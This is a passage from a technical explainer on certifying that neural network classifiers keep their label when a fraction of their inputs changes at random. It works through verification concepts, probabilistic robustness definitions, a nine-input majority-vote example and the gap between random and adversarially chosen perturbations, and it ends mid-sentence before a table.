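# Certifying that a neural network's output is stable when a fraction of its inputs is changed at random

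## What a network computes and what it means to verify it

Certifying the stability of a neural network means proving that its output stays the same when part of its input changes. The network is usually a classifier, a program that takes in a list of numbers, such as image pixels or sensor readings, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the research concerns changes that an adversary picks to do damage. A smaller body of work concerns whether the label stays the same, either always or with a stated probability, when a stated fraction of the numbers changes at random.

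Random changes to a network's inputs are common. Records arrive with missing values, transmission errors garble parts of messages, and the draft standard *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists degrading sensors and corrupted audio files among the disturbances a network can encounter. Because nobody chooses these changes to fool the network, a proof that covers the likely ones can be useful even when there is no proof that covers every possible change.

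### From numbers to a label

A trained network is a fixed function because its weights and biases, the many internal numbers that training adjusts, stay constant after training. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, wrote such a network as a function f from n real numbers to m real numbers. The n numbers are the input coordinates, and the m numbers are scores, one per class. The label is the class with the highest score.

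In a feedforward network, values pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer normally returns its sums without applying this function.

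*Learning to Split* (2025) contains an example small enough to work by hand. It has two input coordinates and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (0.3, 0.7), the first unit receives 0.6 and passes it through. The second receives −0.4 and returns zero, so the output is −0.6. Once we know which units return zero and which pass their value through, the rest of the calculation is linear. But each extra unit can double the number of possible combinations, which is a large part of why exact proofs take so much computing time.

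With only two classes, a single number determines the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one class score from the other, F = F₁ − F₂, so the label depends only on the sign of F. Inputs where F equals zero lie on the decision boundary. Much the same approach works for a classifier with more classes at any one input. The label holds as long as the score of the top-scoring class minus the score of each other class stays above zero.

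### Testing and proving

Running the little network on (0.3, 0.7) tests its output at that point only. Verification means proving that a property of the output holds for every input in a given set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that tools usually search for a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the property. If they can show that none exists, they have proved that the property holds.

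In *Learning to Split*, the set is the box with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output is ever −0.5 or lower. The point from the single test, (0.3, 0.7), lies in the box and gives −0.6, so that one run is enough to refute the claim that the output stays above −0.5 for all inputs in the box.

Running the network can't establish a claim about every input in the box. The box contains infinitely many points, so even a million runs that agree with the claim could miss an exception. We can prove that the output never rises above zero in the box by considering two cases that together cover it. If x₁ is zero or negative, both units return zero, so the network does too. If x₁ is positive, the first term subtracts 2x₁ and the second adds at most x₁, so the output is at most −x₁.

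Testing every member of a finite set of inputs is a valid proof, but it is practical only when the set is small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. One of the contest's benchmarks uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input coordinates. There are about 11 billion ways to choose two of those coordinates, even before counting the new values they could take.

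### Proof, counterexample or nothing

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result may just mean that the verifier ran out of time. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it proves every property that is true. Brau and colleagues instead call a verifier complete when it produces a counterexample every time the property fails, so anyone comparing tools has to check which sense a paper intends.

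A sound verifier can be incomplete, as the two-input network shows. Suppose a verifier tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take over the box. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −2 and 1. These bounds are correct, and they prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. But they can't prove that it never exceeds 0.5, even though its true maximum is 0. The upper bound is too loose because the verifier treats the two units as independent, when the second can reach 1 only at x₁ = 1, where the first equals 2.

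Splitting the box in two at x₁ = 0.5 fixes this. When x₁ is at most 0.5, the second unit adds at most 0.5 and the first can only subtract, so the output is at most 0.5. When x₁ is at least 0.5, the first unit subtracts at least 1 and the second adds at most 1, so the output is at most 0. These two bounds complete the proof with one extra round of arithmetic. The best tools in the 2026 contest use broadly the same method, called branch and bound, but with much tighter bounds.

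Soundness is the property that matters for a certificate. Szász and colleagues point out that completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none will return "true" for every true property, but also for many false ones. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that designers of newer verifiers commonly gave up completeness to keep soundness and still finish on larger networks.

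A verification tool can have bugs even when the method it implements has been proved sound. In the contest's scoring, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Despite this penalty, 8 of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The counts ranged from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation.

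Inconclusive results are also common, even for networks trained to be easy to certify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 stability questions about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 questions unresolved, or about 5 percent. The rate for the worst of the six classifiers was 14 percent.

The program a machine runs also differs from the function in the proof, because verifiers treat f as a function of exact real numbers, while computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the machine adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such details of their hardware and software and change their output accordingly, and every verifier they tried failed to catch this. They designed these networks to be malicious, so the result is little evidence of how often rounding changes the output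 of an ordinary network. Still, a proof of stability strictly applies only to the ideal function unless someone has dealt with rounding separately.

### Stability in the ISO/IEC standard

Terminology in this area is inconsistent, but an international standard provides definitions. *ISO/IEC 24029-2* (ISO/IEC, 2023), which covers the use of mathematical proof to assess neural networks, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs are changed. The corresponding term, sensitivity, is the extent to which the output varies.

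The standard gives two forms of question about stability. The closed form is "is the variation under this threshold?" and the open form is "what is the largest stable domain?", where a domain is a set of possible inputs. For a classifier, the closed question is whether the label stays the same across a given set of altered inputs, and the open question is how large that set can get before the label changes. A complete verifier for the closed question can also answer the open one by testing larger and smaller sets until it finds the limit.

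The domain can let only some coordinates change. The introductory example in the standard is whether changing the value of one arbitrary pixel can alter the label "car". In the 2026 contest, a benchmark from Collins Aerospace perturbs between 2 and 16 of the inputs to networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor data. "A fraction of the inputs" can mean several things, which lead to different guarantees.

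Most such questions are local, meaning that they concern altered versions of one given input. ISO/IEC noted that local properties are easier to specify than global ones, which cover all possible inputs, but that a local guarantee does not carry over to other images in the dataset. A local guarantee also does not show that the original label was right. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby.

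The standard's criterion for a classifier is that the decision holds for every input in the domain, and checking a set of examples is not enough. A network that keeps its label under 99.9 percent of the permitted changes therefore fails, as does one that keeps it under only half. This is stricter than the standard's definition suggests, since the word "extent" in it could be read as a probability.

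By contrast, the draft companion standard on statistical methods lets a network pass if the estimated probability of a changed output is below a level set in advance, and it states that such estimates are not sound. A proof about a probability falls between the two documents' approaches. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this middle course. It starts from a probability distribution over inputs and computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the probability of a safe output, and this guarantee does not depend on which inputs happen to be sampled.

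### A majority vote of nine

These questions are easier to follow on a network small enough to count through by hand. Our example has nine input coordinates, each either 0 or 1, and outputs whichever value is in the majority. Ties cannot occur because nine is odd.

One unit is enough to compute this. It gives all nine coordinates the same weight, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold of 4.5:

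```
x1 --(weight 1)--+
x2 --(weight 1)--+
x3 --(weight 1)--+
 .               +-->  F = x1 + x2 + ... + x9 - 4.5
 .               |
x9 --(weight 1)--+     F > 0 : label 1
                       F < 0 : label 0
```

This is a binary classifier in the sense above, with the label given by the sign of F. It is a threshold unit, not a ReLU, but two ReLUs can replace it. If s is the number of ones, then ReLU(s − 4) − ReLU(s − 5) equals 0 when s is 4 or less and 1 when s is 5 or more. Rounding causes no error here because computers add small whole numbers exactly.

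The input to examine has seven ones and two zeros, say (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The total is 7, F is 2.5, and the label is 1. Changing a coordinate means flipping it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

One closed question is whether the label survives every change to at most two coordinates. Testing all 46 inputs (the original, 9 with one flip and 36 with two) would answer it, but reasoning is faster. Each flip lowers the total by at most 1, so two flips leave at least 5, which is still above the threshold. The same reasoning would work just as well for a vote among a million coordinates, where testing every case would take far longer.

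The answer to the open question, the largest number of flips that can never change the label, is two. Flipping three of the ones lowers the total to 4, which changes the label. If at least one of the three flips lands on a zero, that flip adds to the total, so the total stays at 6 or more and the label is still 1.

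## What "stable under a changed fraction of inputs" can mean

The claim that a network is stable when 10 percent of its inputs change can refer to the coordinates of a single input or to whole inputs. In the first case, 10 of 100 sensor readings might be wrong. In the second, the percentage is the share of images or records reaching the network that get a stable output. Proofs about faulty sensors and missing values have to use the first meaning, but one of the earliest definitions of probabilistic robustness uses the second.

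### A fraction of all inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, start with a distribution D over the inputs that a network meets in use. They draw two inputs, x and x′, independently from D, and keep the pair only if the distance between them is at most r. A network f is probabilistically robust if

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε

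The double bars stand for distance. For all but at most a share ε of pairs of nearby inputs, the outputs differ by at most L times as much as the inputs do. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz, with constant L, if it obeys this limit for all pairs. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues later gave the version that allows exceptions a clearer name, probabilistic Lipschitzness.

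In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso justified allowing exceptions by arguing that a network that fails only at very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. One bad pair can't refute a claim that tolerates a share ε of them, unlike the claim about the two-input network and its box, which one bad run was enough to refute.

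The definition fits faulty coordinates poorly, though, because x′ is a second genuine input that happens to lie near x, not a damaged copy of it. Such pairs can be extremely rare. If D makes all 100-bit strings equally likely, two draws differ in at most two places with probability about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. Real data cluster far more than that, but a record with three dead sensors may still have no counterpart in D.

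The definition also concerns scores, not labels. In the majority vote of nine, changing j coordinates moves the score F by at most j. If distance is the number of changed coordinates, the network satisfies the definition with L = 1 and ε = 0, the best possible values. Yet at an input with five ones, flipping any one of them changes the label.

### A fraction of one input

The coordinate reading starts from a given input x and a perturbation distribution, the rule that says which coordinates change, how often, and to what values. Let x′ be an altered copy of x drawn by that rule. The stability rate at x is

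s(x) = Pr( label(x′) = label(x) )

and the violation rate is 1 − s(x).

This quantity has several names. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "adversarial density" for the share of inputs around x that are adversarial examples. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network ε-robust at x if more than 1 − ε of the surrounding region gets the correct label. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls s(x) local probabilistic robustness, so "probabilistic robustness" now refers to a property of one input in some papers and of random pairs in others.

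The formula leaves a lot open. Anyone making a precise claim has to say how many coordinates change, what happens to their values, whether the claim covers one input or many, and whether it allows exceptions. For flipped binary coordinates, the main combinations are these, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of n:

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| At x, no change to k or fewer coordinates alters the label | label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ that differs from x in at most k coordinates |
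| At x, exactly k random flips rarely alter it | sₖ(x) = (choices of k flips that keep the label) / C(n, k) ≥ 1 − ε |
| At x, independent flips at rate q rarely alter it | Σₖ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ sₖ(x) ≥ 1 − ε |
| Averaged over inputs, random changes rarely alter it | E[s(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D |
| Most inputs have a high stability rate | Pr( s(x) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − γ, with x drawn from D |

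One combination is missing because it is nearly useless. It requires that changing any one coordinate never changes the label, whatever the input. On binary inputs, only a constant network satisfies this. If two inputs had different labels, we could turn one into the other by flipping one coordinate at a time, and the label would have to change at some step.

### Counting flips in the majority vote

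At the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the label is 1, and no two flips can change it. With more flips, we can count the cases in which the label changes.

Three flips change the label only if all three land on ones, which happens in C(7, 3) = 35 of 84 cases. Four flips also change it only if they all land on ones, because if one lands on a zero, three ones are lost and one is gained, which leaves five. All four land on ones in C(7, 4) = 35 of 126 cases. With five flips, the label stays the same only if both zeros are flipped, which happens in 35 of 126 cases, so it changes in the other 91.

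| Coordinates flipped | Possible choices | Choices that change the label | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 126 | 35 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 126 | 91 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 84 | 49 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

So the stability rate goes up when we flip a fourth coordinate, and again with a sixth. A proof that the rate is at least 0.7 for four flips therefore doesn't guarantee the same bound for three. Worst-case certificates don't have this problem, because a proof that covers every change to at most four coordinates also covers every change to at most three.

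### How many coordinates change

"A third of the coordinates change" can mean that exactly three of the nine change, or that each one changes independently with probability 1/3. The stability rate is 0.58 under the first meaning and 0.73 under the second. The second rate is higher because fewer than three coordinates change 38 percent of the time, and the output is always stable when that happens.

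Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use another rule, which applies to explanations of a classifier's output. An explanation here is a set of input features that is enough to produce the label when all other features are hidden. In one of their examples, a few image patches produce the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more changes it to "coral reef". The stability rate is the share of all ways of revealing up to r extra features that keep the label, and an explanation is "hard stable" if that share is 1. Large sets usually far outnumber small ones, so most of the sets counted have r extra features or close to it. In our nine-coordinate example, counting every way of flipping up to three coordinates gives a rate of 95/130, or 0.73, and 84 of the 130 cases flip exactly three.

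Whether an exact fraction of the coordinates changes or each coordinate changes independently usually matters less when a network has many input coordinates. If each of 150,528 coordinates changes independently with probability 0.1, the number of changes averages about 15,050 and rarely differs from that by more than 350.

The independent model also comes in several notations. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) illustrates it with voting machines that each record the opposite vote with probability 0.01. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) instead redraws each bit with some probability, using a fair coin toss. Half of those tosses land on the old value, so the redraw probability is twice the equivalent flip probability. For example, a redraw probability of 0.02 describes the same noise as a flip probability of 0.01.

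### What happens to the changed values

For the majority vote, we can pick three coordinates at random and compare what different kinds of damage do:

- Flipping all three gives a stability rate of 0.58.
- Replacing each with a fair coin toss gives 0.95, because the label now changes only if all three are ones and all three tosses come up zero.
- Setting all three to 0 gives 0.58, but setting them all to 1 gives 1.
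- Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each gives 0.93.

Masking, which overwrites a value with a fixed default, also removes the zigzag from the table. If the default is 0, masking can only lower the total, and the rate falls from 0.58 for three masked coordinates to 0.17 for four and 0 for five.

Missing inputs are often replaced with default values. Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, note that when a road sensor stops reporting, its readings are usually replaced with its average from the training data. They tested a traffic forecaster that pools data from all sensors. On one highway network, its error was 42.9 percent lower than that of a forecaster that treats each sensor separately. After half the sensors stopped reporting, its error was 7.4 percent higher, measured only at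 the sensors that still worked.

When coordinates can take more than two values, a claim also needs a rule for choosing the new value. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) keeps each coordinate with a fixed probability and otherwise picks uniformly among the other possible values. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) gives zeros and non-zero values different probabilities of changing. This suits sparse data, where flipping zeros and ones at the same rate would add many more ones than it removed.

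The changed fraction q does not usefully describe every corruption. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) includes impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels and can result from bit errors, but also fog and defocus blur, which change nearly the whole image. For fog and blur, q is close to 1 even when the corruption is mild, so the size of the change matters instead.

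Results for one kind of damage may not carry over to another, so a stability rate for lost sensors is no substitute for one for noisy sensors, even at the same k. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) compares event detectors on eight-channel seismic, borehole and machine-vibration data, all trained with randomly silenced channels. A deliberately redundant design had no advantage over simpler ones when channels went missing. With added noise nearly twice as strong as the signal, however, the redundant design scored 0.939 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while the convolutional networks scored between 0.532 and 0.572.

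### One input or many

Two random flips never change the label at our input with seven ones. Averaged over all 512 possible inputs, they change it 27 percent of the time, because nearly half of the inputs have four or five ones and are next to the threshold.

An average stability rate does not show how failures are spread across records. A rate of 0.95 could mean that every record has a 5 percent chance of a changed label, or that 1 record in 20 always fails and the rest never do. The last formula in the table separates these cases but needs a second threshold. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that such claims are already hard to read, and that estimating them from samples adds another layer, giving the probability that a probability is below some level. They are right that each threshold needs its own justification. But merging the layers would shorten the claim without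 making it clearer, because one layer describes the risk of unlucky faults and the other the risk of drawing unrepresentative test samples.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) distinguishes a changed prediction from a wrong one. The distinction matters because a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable. The paper's overall measure therefore compares the network's label for the altered input with the true class, and averages over inputs and perturbations. This is a sensible way to judge a classifier, but it mixes instability with ordinary error. A network whose predictions never change still has a 10 percent failure rate if it mislabels 10 percent of clean inputs.

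### Two hard cases

Parity outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Each flip changes the output, so at every input the stability rate is 0 when the number of flips k is odd and 1 when k is even. If each of n coordinates flips independently with probability q, the violation rate is (1 − (1 − 2q)ⁿ)/2. At a 1 percent flip rate, this is about 0.43 with 100 coordinates and almost exactly 0.5 with 1,000.

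For large n, changing an exact number of coordinates usually has nearly the same effect as changing each one independently, but this fails for parity. Flipping exactly 10 of 1,000 coordinates never changes the parity, while flipping each with probability 0.01 changes it half the time. A certificate for "1 percent of the coordinates" could therefore be true under one model and badly false under the other.

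The other case is a function that copies its first coordinate and ignores the rest. Its output changes exactly when that coordinate does, which has probability q under independent flips and k/n = q under exactly k flips. This probability doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so with a million coordinates and a 1 percent fault rate, the stability rate is still 0.99. Yet flipping the first coordinate always changes the output, so no worst-case certificate exists for even one arbitrary flip.

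These functions differ in how many coordinates matter at once. Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, define the sensitivity σ as the largest number of coordinates, over all inputs, that would each change the output if flipped alone. They flip k random coordinates one after another. After i flips, n − i coordinates remain and at most σ of them can change the output, so the next flip changes it with probability at most σ/(n − i). Summing over the k flips gives a violation rate of at most σk/(n − k + 1). For the copying function σ is 1, so with three flips out of nine the bound is 3/7, not far above the true value of 1/3. For parity σ is n, so the bound is at least 1, which any rate satisfies.

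### Other uses of the word

In learning theory, algorithmic stability concerns changes to the training data. A training procedure is stable if, for example, training on 999 handwritten letters instead of 1,000 produces a similar classifier. This compares two trained networks, whereas the stability rate describes one network with fixed weights.

In the study of dynamical systems, stability usually means that a system stays near its resting state, or returns to it, after a disturbance. This meaning doesn't apply to a classifier that runs once on one input, because it has no state that changes over time. It can matter when a network controls a machine, because each output then affects the next input, but a certificate for a single label doesn't show that the machine is stable in this sense.

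Fault tolerance concerns damage inside the network. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) analyses random bit flips in stored parameters. In a floating-point number, a flip in the exponent can multiply a weight by an enormous factor, while in a network built from lookup tables, a flipped entry affects the output only for inputs that select that entry. Fault tolerance and tolerance to changed inputs do not imply each other. The majority vote can tolerate two bad inputs, but it is a single unit with no backup.

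### When faults come together

Real faults often occur in groups, which is a serious objection to the simple models in the table. Shabanpour and colleagues point out that power interruptions disable contiguous blocks of a sensor network. Suppose our nine coordinates have three power supplies, each serving three consecutive coordinates, and one supply fails at random and flips its whole group. Each coordinate still has a 1/3 chance of flipping, and exactly three still flip. But two of the three groups consist entirely of ones, so the stability rate drops from 0.58 to 0.33. Grouping can also raise the rate. If we rewire the supplies so that the two zeros are in different groups, only one group is all ones, and the rate is 0.67.

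The definition of the stability rate allows this. A perturbation distribution can be any rule, including "pick one supply and flip its group", and it can depend on the current readings, as when sensors fail because the value they measure is extreme. Li and colleagues, whose verifier bounds the probability of a safe output, describe input noise by a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix records how strongly the errors in each pair of coordinates vary together. That works for drifting sensors, but a single Gaussian can't express the failure of one randomly chosen block.

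Correlation between input changes is harder to handle when nobody has measured it. A worst-case certificate still holds, and the label in our example stays the same under any two flips, whatever caused them. But a bound on the stability rate holds only for the distribution assumed in the proof. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained against one kind of random perturbation also held up well against others, so an approximate distribution may be good enough for training, though it is not good enough for a guarantee.

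*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) replaces the single assumed distribution with a set of admissible ones and looks for a conservative estimate over the set. How useful this is depends on the set. If it contains every distribution over the permitted changes, the worst one puts all its weight on the most damaging change, which makes this the worst-case question again.

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) keep what is known about each coordinate and bound the dependence between coordinates. A copula is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one, and theirs is imprecise because they specify only an upper and a lower limit for it. Their method computes bounds on the probability of a safe output that hold for every form of dependence within those limits.

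Such bounds can be wide when little is known. Suppose we know only that each coordinate in the majority vote flips with probability 1/3. The stability rate can then be as high as 1. In the worst case, the two zeros and no ones flip with probability 4/15, which keeps the label. Otherwise, three more ones than zeros flip, which changes it. From the individual flip probabilities alone, we can therefore guarantee a stability rate of only 0.27, compared with 0.73 if we also know that the flips are independent.

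## Random changes compared with chosen changes

In the majority vote with seven ones, three well-chosen flips change the label, while three random flips change it 42 percent of the time. Choosing the flips helps moderately in that case, but it can help much more in networks with hundreds of inputs. An adversary may need to change less than 1 percent of those inputs to change the label, even when random changes to a third of them would usually leave it the same.

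### Random networks on strings of bits

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) calculated the size of this gap for one family of networks. These are untrained ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights and biases. They take n bits as input and assign a label by the sign of a single output score. The layers are very wide because, as the width grows, the scores at any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, which is easy to calculate with.

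The first theorem concerns the flip distance, the smallest number of coordinates whose change alters the label at a given input. For large n, its average over random networks is at least

√( n / (2π ln n) )

The second theorem is about flipping random bits of the same input, one after another and never the same bit twice, until the label changes. The average number of flips this takes grows in proportion to n. The theorem does not give the constant, but a heuristic argument gives at least n/4, and simulations of networks with two hidden layers gave about n/3.

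| Input bits (n) | Chosen flips needed | Random flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | about 4 | about 260 |
| 10,000 | about 13 | about 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | about 107 | about 330,000 |

The input size in the first row is that of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image. Larger inputs can tolerate more chosen flips, but that number falls as a fraction of the input, from 0.55 percent in the first row to 0.01 percent in the last. The fraction for random flips stays at about a third.

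For an input with 784 bits and a score one standard deviation from zero, the formula in the proof gives a probability of about 2 in 10 million that eight random flips, or about 1 percent of the bits, change the label. But there are 3.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose eight bits out of 784, so on average about 600 billion of those choices change the label. With eight flips, the stability rate is therefore almost 1, but a worst-case certificate is impossible.

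Even if it takes 260 random flips on average to change the label, 200 can be enough. Inputs with scores near zero change label after only a few flips, while a run that never changes the label counts as n flips, which raises the average. By the same formula, flipping a random 10 percent of the bits changes the label in about 18 percent of networks.

### Why choosing the flips helps so much

De Palma and colleagues explain both growth rates with a short heuristic argument. The constants are simplest when the networks have no biases and the score is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over random networks.

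Flipping one bit then changes the score by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 2/√n. For n = 784, √n is 28, so a typical flip moves the score by about 0.07.

Random flips push the score up about as often as down, so they mostly cancel. If the changes are independent, their variances add, and after h flips the total change has a standard deviation of 2√(h/n). This reaches 1, the typical size of the score, when h = n/4, which is 196 flips for n = 784.

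An adversary can compare all n possible flips and pick the most damaging one. The largest of n independent standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln n), which is 3.65 for n = 784, so the best flip moves the score about 0.26 toward zero. The next best flips push in the same direction, so their effects add up, and four flips are enough to cover a distance of 1. For general n, the number of flips needed is √(n/(8 ln n)).

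The assumption that the changes are independent is the weak point, but it does little harm to the result for chosen flips. The proof gives 0.399 instead of 0.354, and the simulations gave 0.405.

### What survives training

Training can destroy this kind of stability, for example if the network learns to copy a single input bit. To test a more ordinary task, De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using images from the MNIST dataset reduced to 784 black or white pixels each. The networks reached 98.8 percent accuracy on test images.

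The average flip distance of the trained networks stayed close to the predicted 4.33 on random bit strings but was larger on real images. Across 20 such networks, it averaged 10.47 for test images that the network classified correctly and 2.30 for those it got wrong.

These figures come from a greedy search that flips the most damaging bit at each step. The search can miss a smaller set of flips that also works, so the true flip distances may be smaller. However good the verifier is, a worst-case certificate for the correctly classified images can therefore only cover changes to less than 1.4 percent of the pixels on average.

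All the images in the experiment have 784 pixels, so it tests the formula at only one value of n and can't show how the flip distance grows with n in trained networks. De Palma and colleagues also didn't count random flips on the trained networks, so the n/3 result has support only for untrained ones.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020), a follow-up, reports a similar gap for real-valued inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the nearest decision boundary is usually at least 1/√n of the input's length away. But the label usually stays the same for a constant fraction of that length along any one direction fixed in advance. Training hardly changed the distance to the nearest boundary on MNIST, but cut it to roughly a third on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

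### Large noise that misses small attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, tested random changes on trained networks. Their noise changes every pixel value, so q is 1 and the size of the change varies. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then looked for damaging changes in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. On average, this simple attack worked on 79 percent of the test images that the networks had classified correctly.

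They then added random noise to each vulnerable image 2,000 times, and counted the image as unstable if even one of the 2,000 noisy copies got a different label. These are the medians over nine of the pairs:

| Size of noise relative to the smallest attack found | Vulnerable test images with any changed label |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

Images that failed this test could still have a high stability rate. With noise ten times the size of the attack, 4.15 percent of the noisy copies of one picture of a cat changed label. For one picture of an aeroplane, 0.2 percent did.

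The explanation is geometric. Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance d, and the noise is uniform over a ball of radius r around the input. Sutton and colleagues proved that the noise crosses the boundary with probability at most

½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one that leads to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise of length r typically moves it only about r/55 toward or away from the boundary.

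Real networks are less stable than this formula suggests. With noise ten times the size of the attack, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per sample, so 2,000 samples should expose at most 0.02 percent of the images. In the experiment, they exposed about 41 percent. The boundaries may curve around the images, or the attack may have missed closer boundaries. The flat model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

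Sutton and colleagues extend the argument from one input to a whole population. In their model, the two classes fill two overlapping balls whose centres lie slightly on either side of a flat boundary. As n grows, the classifier's accuracy approaches 100 percent, almost every input ends up close to the boundary, and random changes of a fixed size almost never alter a label. The last result depends on the typical input still being some distance from the boundary. With two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, random changes kept altering labels no matter how large n became.

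Training on noisy images did not remove the vulnerability. With the strongest noise tested, which could change each pixel value by as much as its full range, median test accuracy over the same nine pairs fell from 95.8 to 84.0 percent. The median share of correctly classified images that were open to attack rose from 90 to 97 percent.

### When a changed coordinate can take any value

A bit can change to only one other value, but if coordinates are real numbers with no upper or lower limit, an adversary can change each one by any amount. In the majority vote with seven 1s, changing a single 1 to −2 lowers the total to 4 and changes the label.

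Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a ReLU network with m classes can usually be fooled through about m coordinates, however many inputs it has. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to get a wrong label. The argument constructs one as follows:

1. Pick any m coordinates and freeze the rest. Near any point, the network is then a linear map from m inputs to m class scores.
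2. Such a map is almost always invertible, so a suitable small change to the m coordinates can move the scores in any desired direction.
3. Pick another input that has the target label, and draw a path from the current scores to the scores of that input.
4. Follow the path in small steps. The linear map changes whenever a ReLU switches on or off, but each step alters the same m coordinates, so the number of changed coordinates never exceeds m.

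The walk can get stuck where a ReLU switches. Allowing one extra coordinate, for m + 1 in total, gives it a way around. On an MNIST network with ten classes, Shamir and colleagues found 11 pixels that could turn a "7" into any other digit. Their search found no solution with 10 pixels.

The construction can require pixel values that no real image has, and Shamir and colleagues could not rule out that the walk takes ever smaller steps without reaching its destination. If the construction does work, random positions offer little protection, because the argument applies to any set of coordinates. An adversary who controls the values may therefore not need to choose which coordinates change. The experiment is weaker evidence for this because it used the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images.

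### Which property to certify

The case for certifying a stability rate assumes that nobody is choosing the changes. Zhao argues that worst-case checks are often unnecessary for systems in benign settings. Safety engineers already work with failure rates, such as the probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system fails when triggered. They require the rate to stay below a set limit, which need not be zero. Zhao therefore links worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability.

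*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against the worst case is too conservative, and proposes robustness to most changes instead of all. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a particular kind of attack as a security problem should give at least one realistic example of it.

On the other side, Sutton and colleagues call the combination of stability under noise and instability under attack dangerous, because a network can look excellent in testing while an attacker can still break it easily. Their premise is that an attacker may turn up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods, give a stark example. The table shows their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with stability rates averaged over correctly classified test images:

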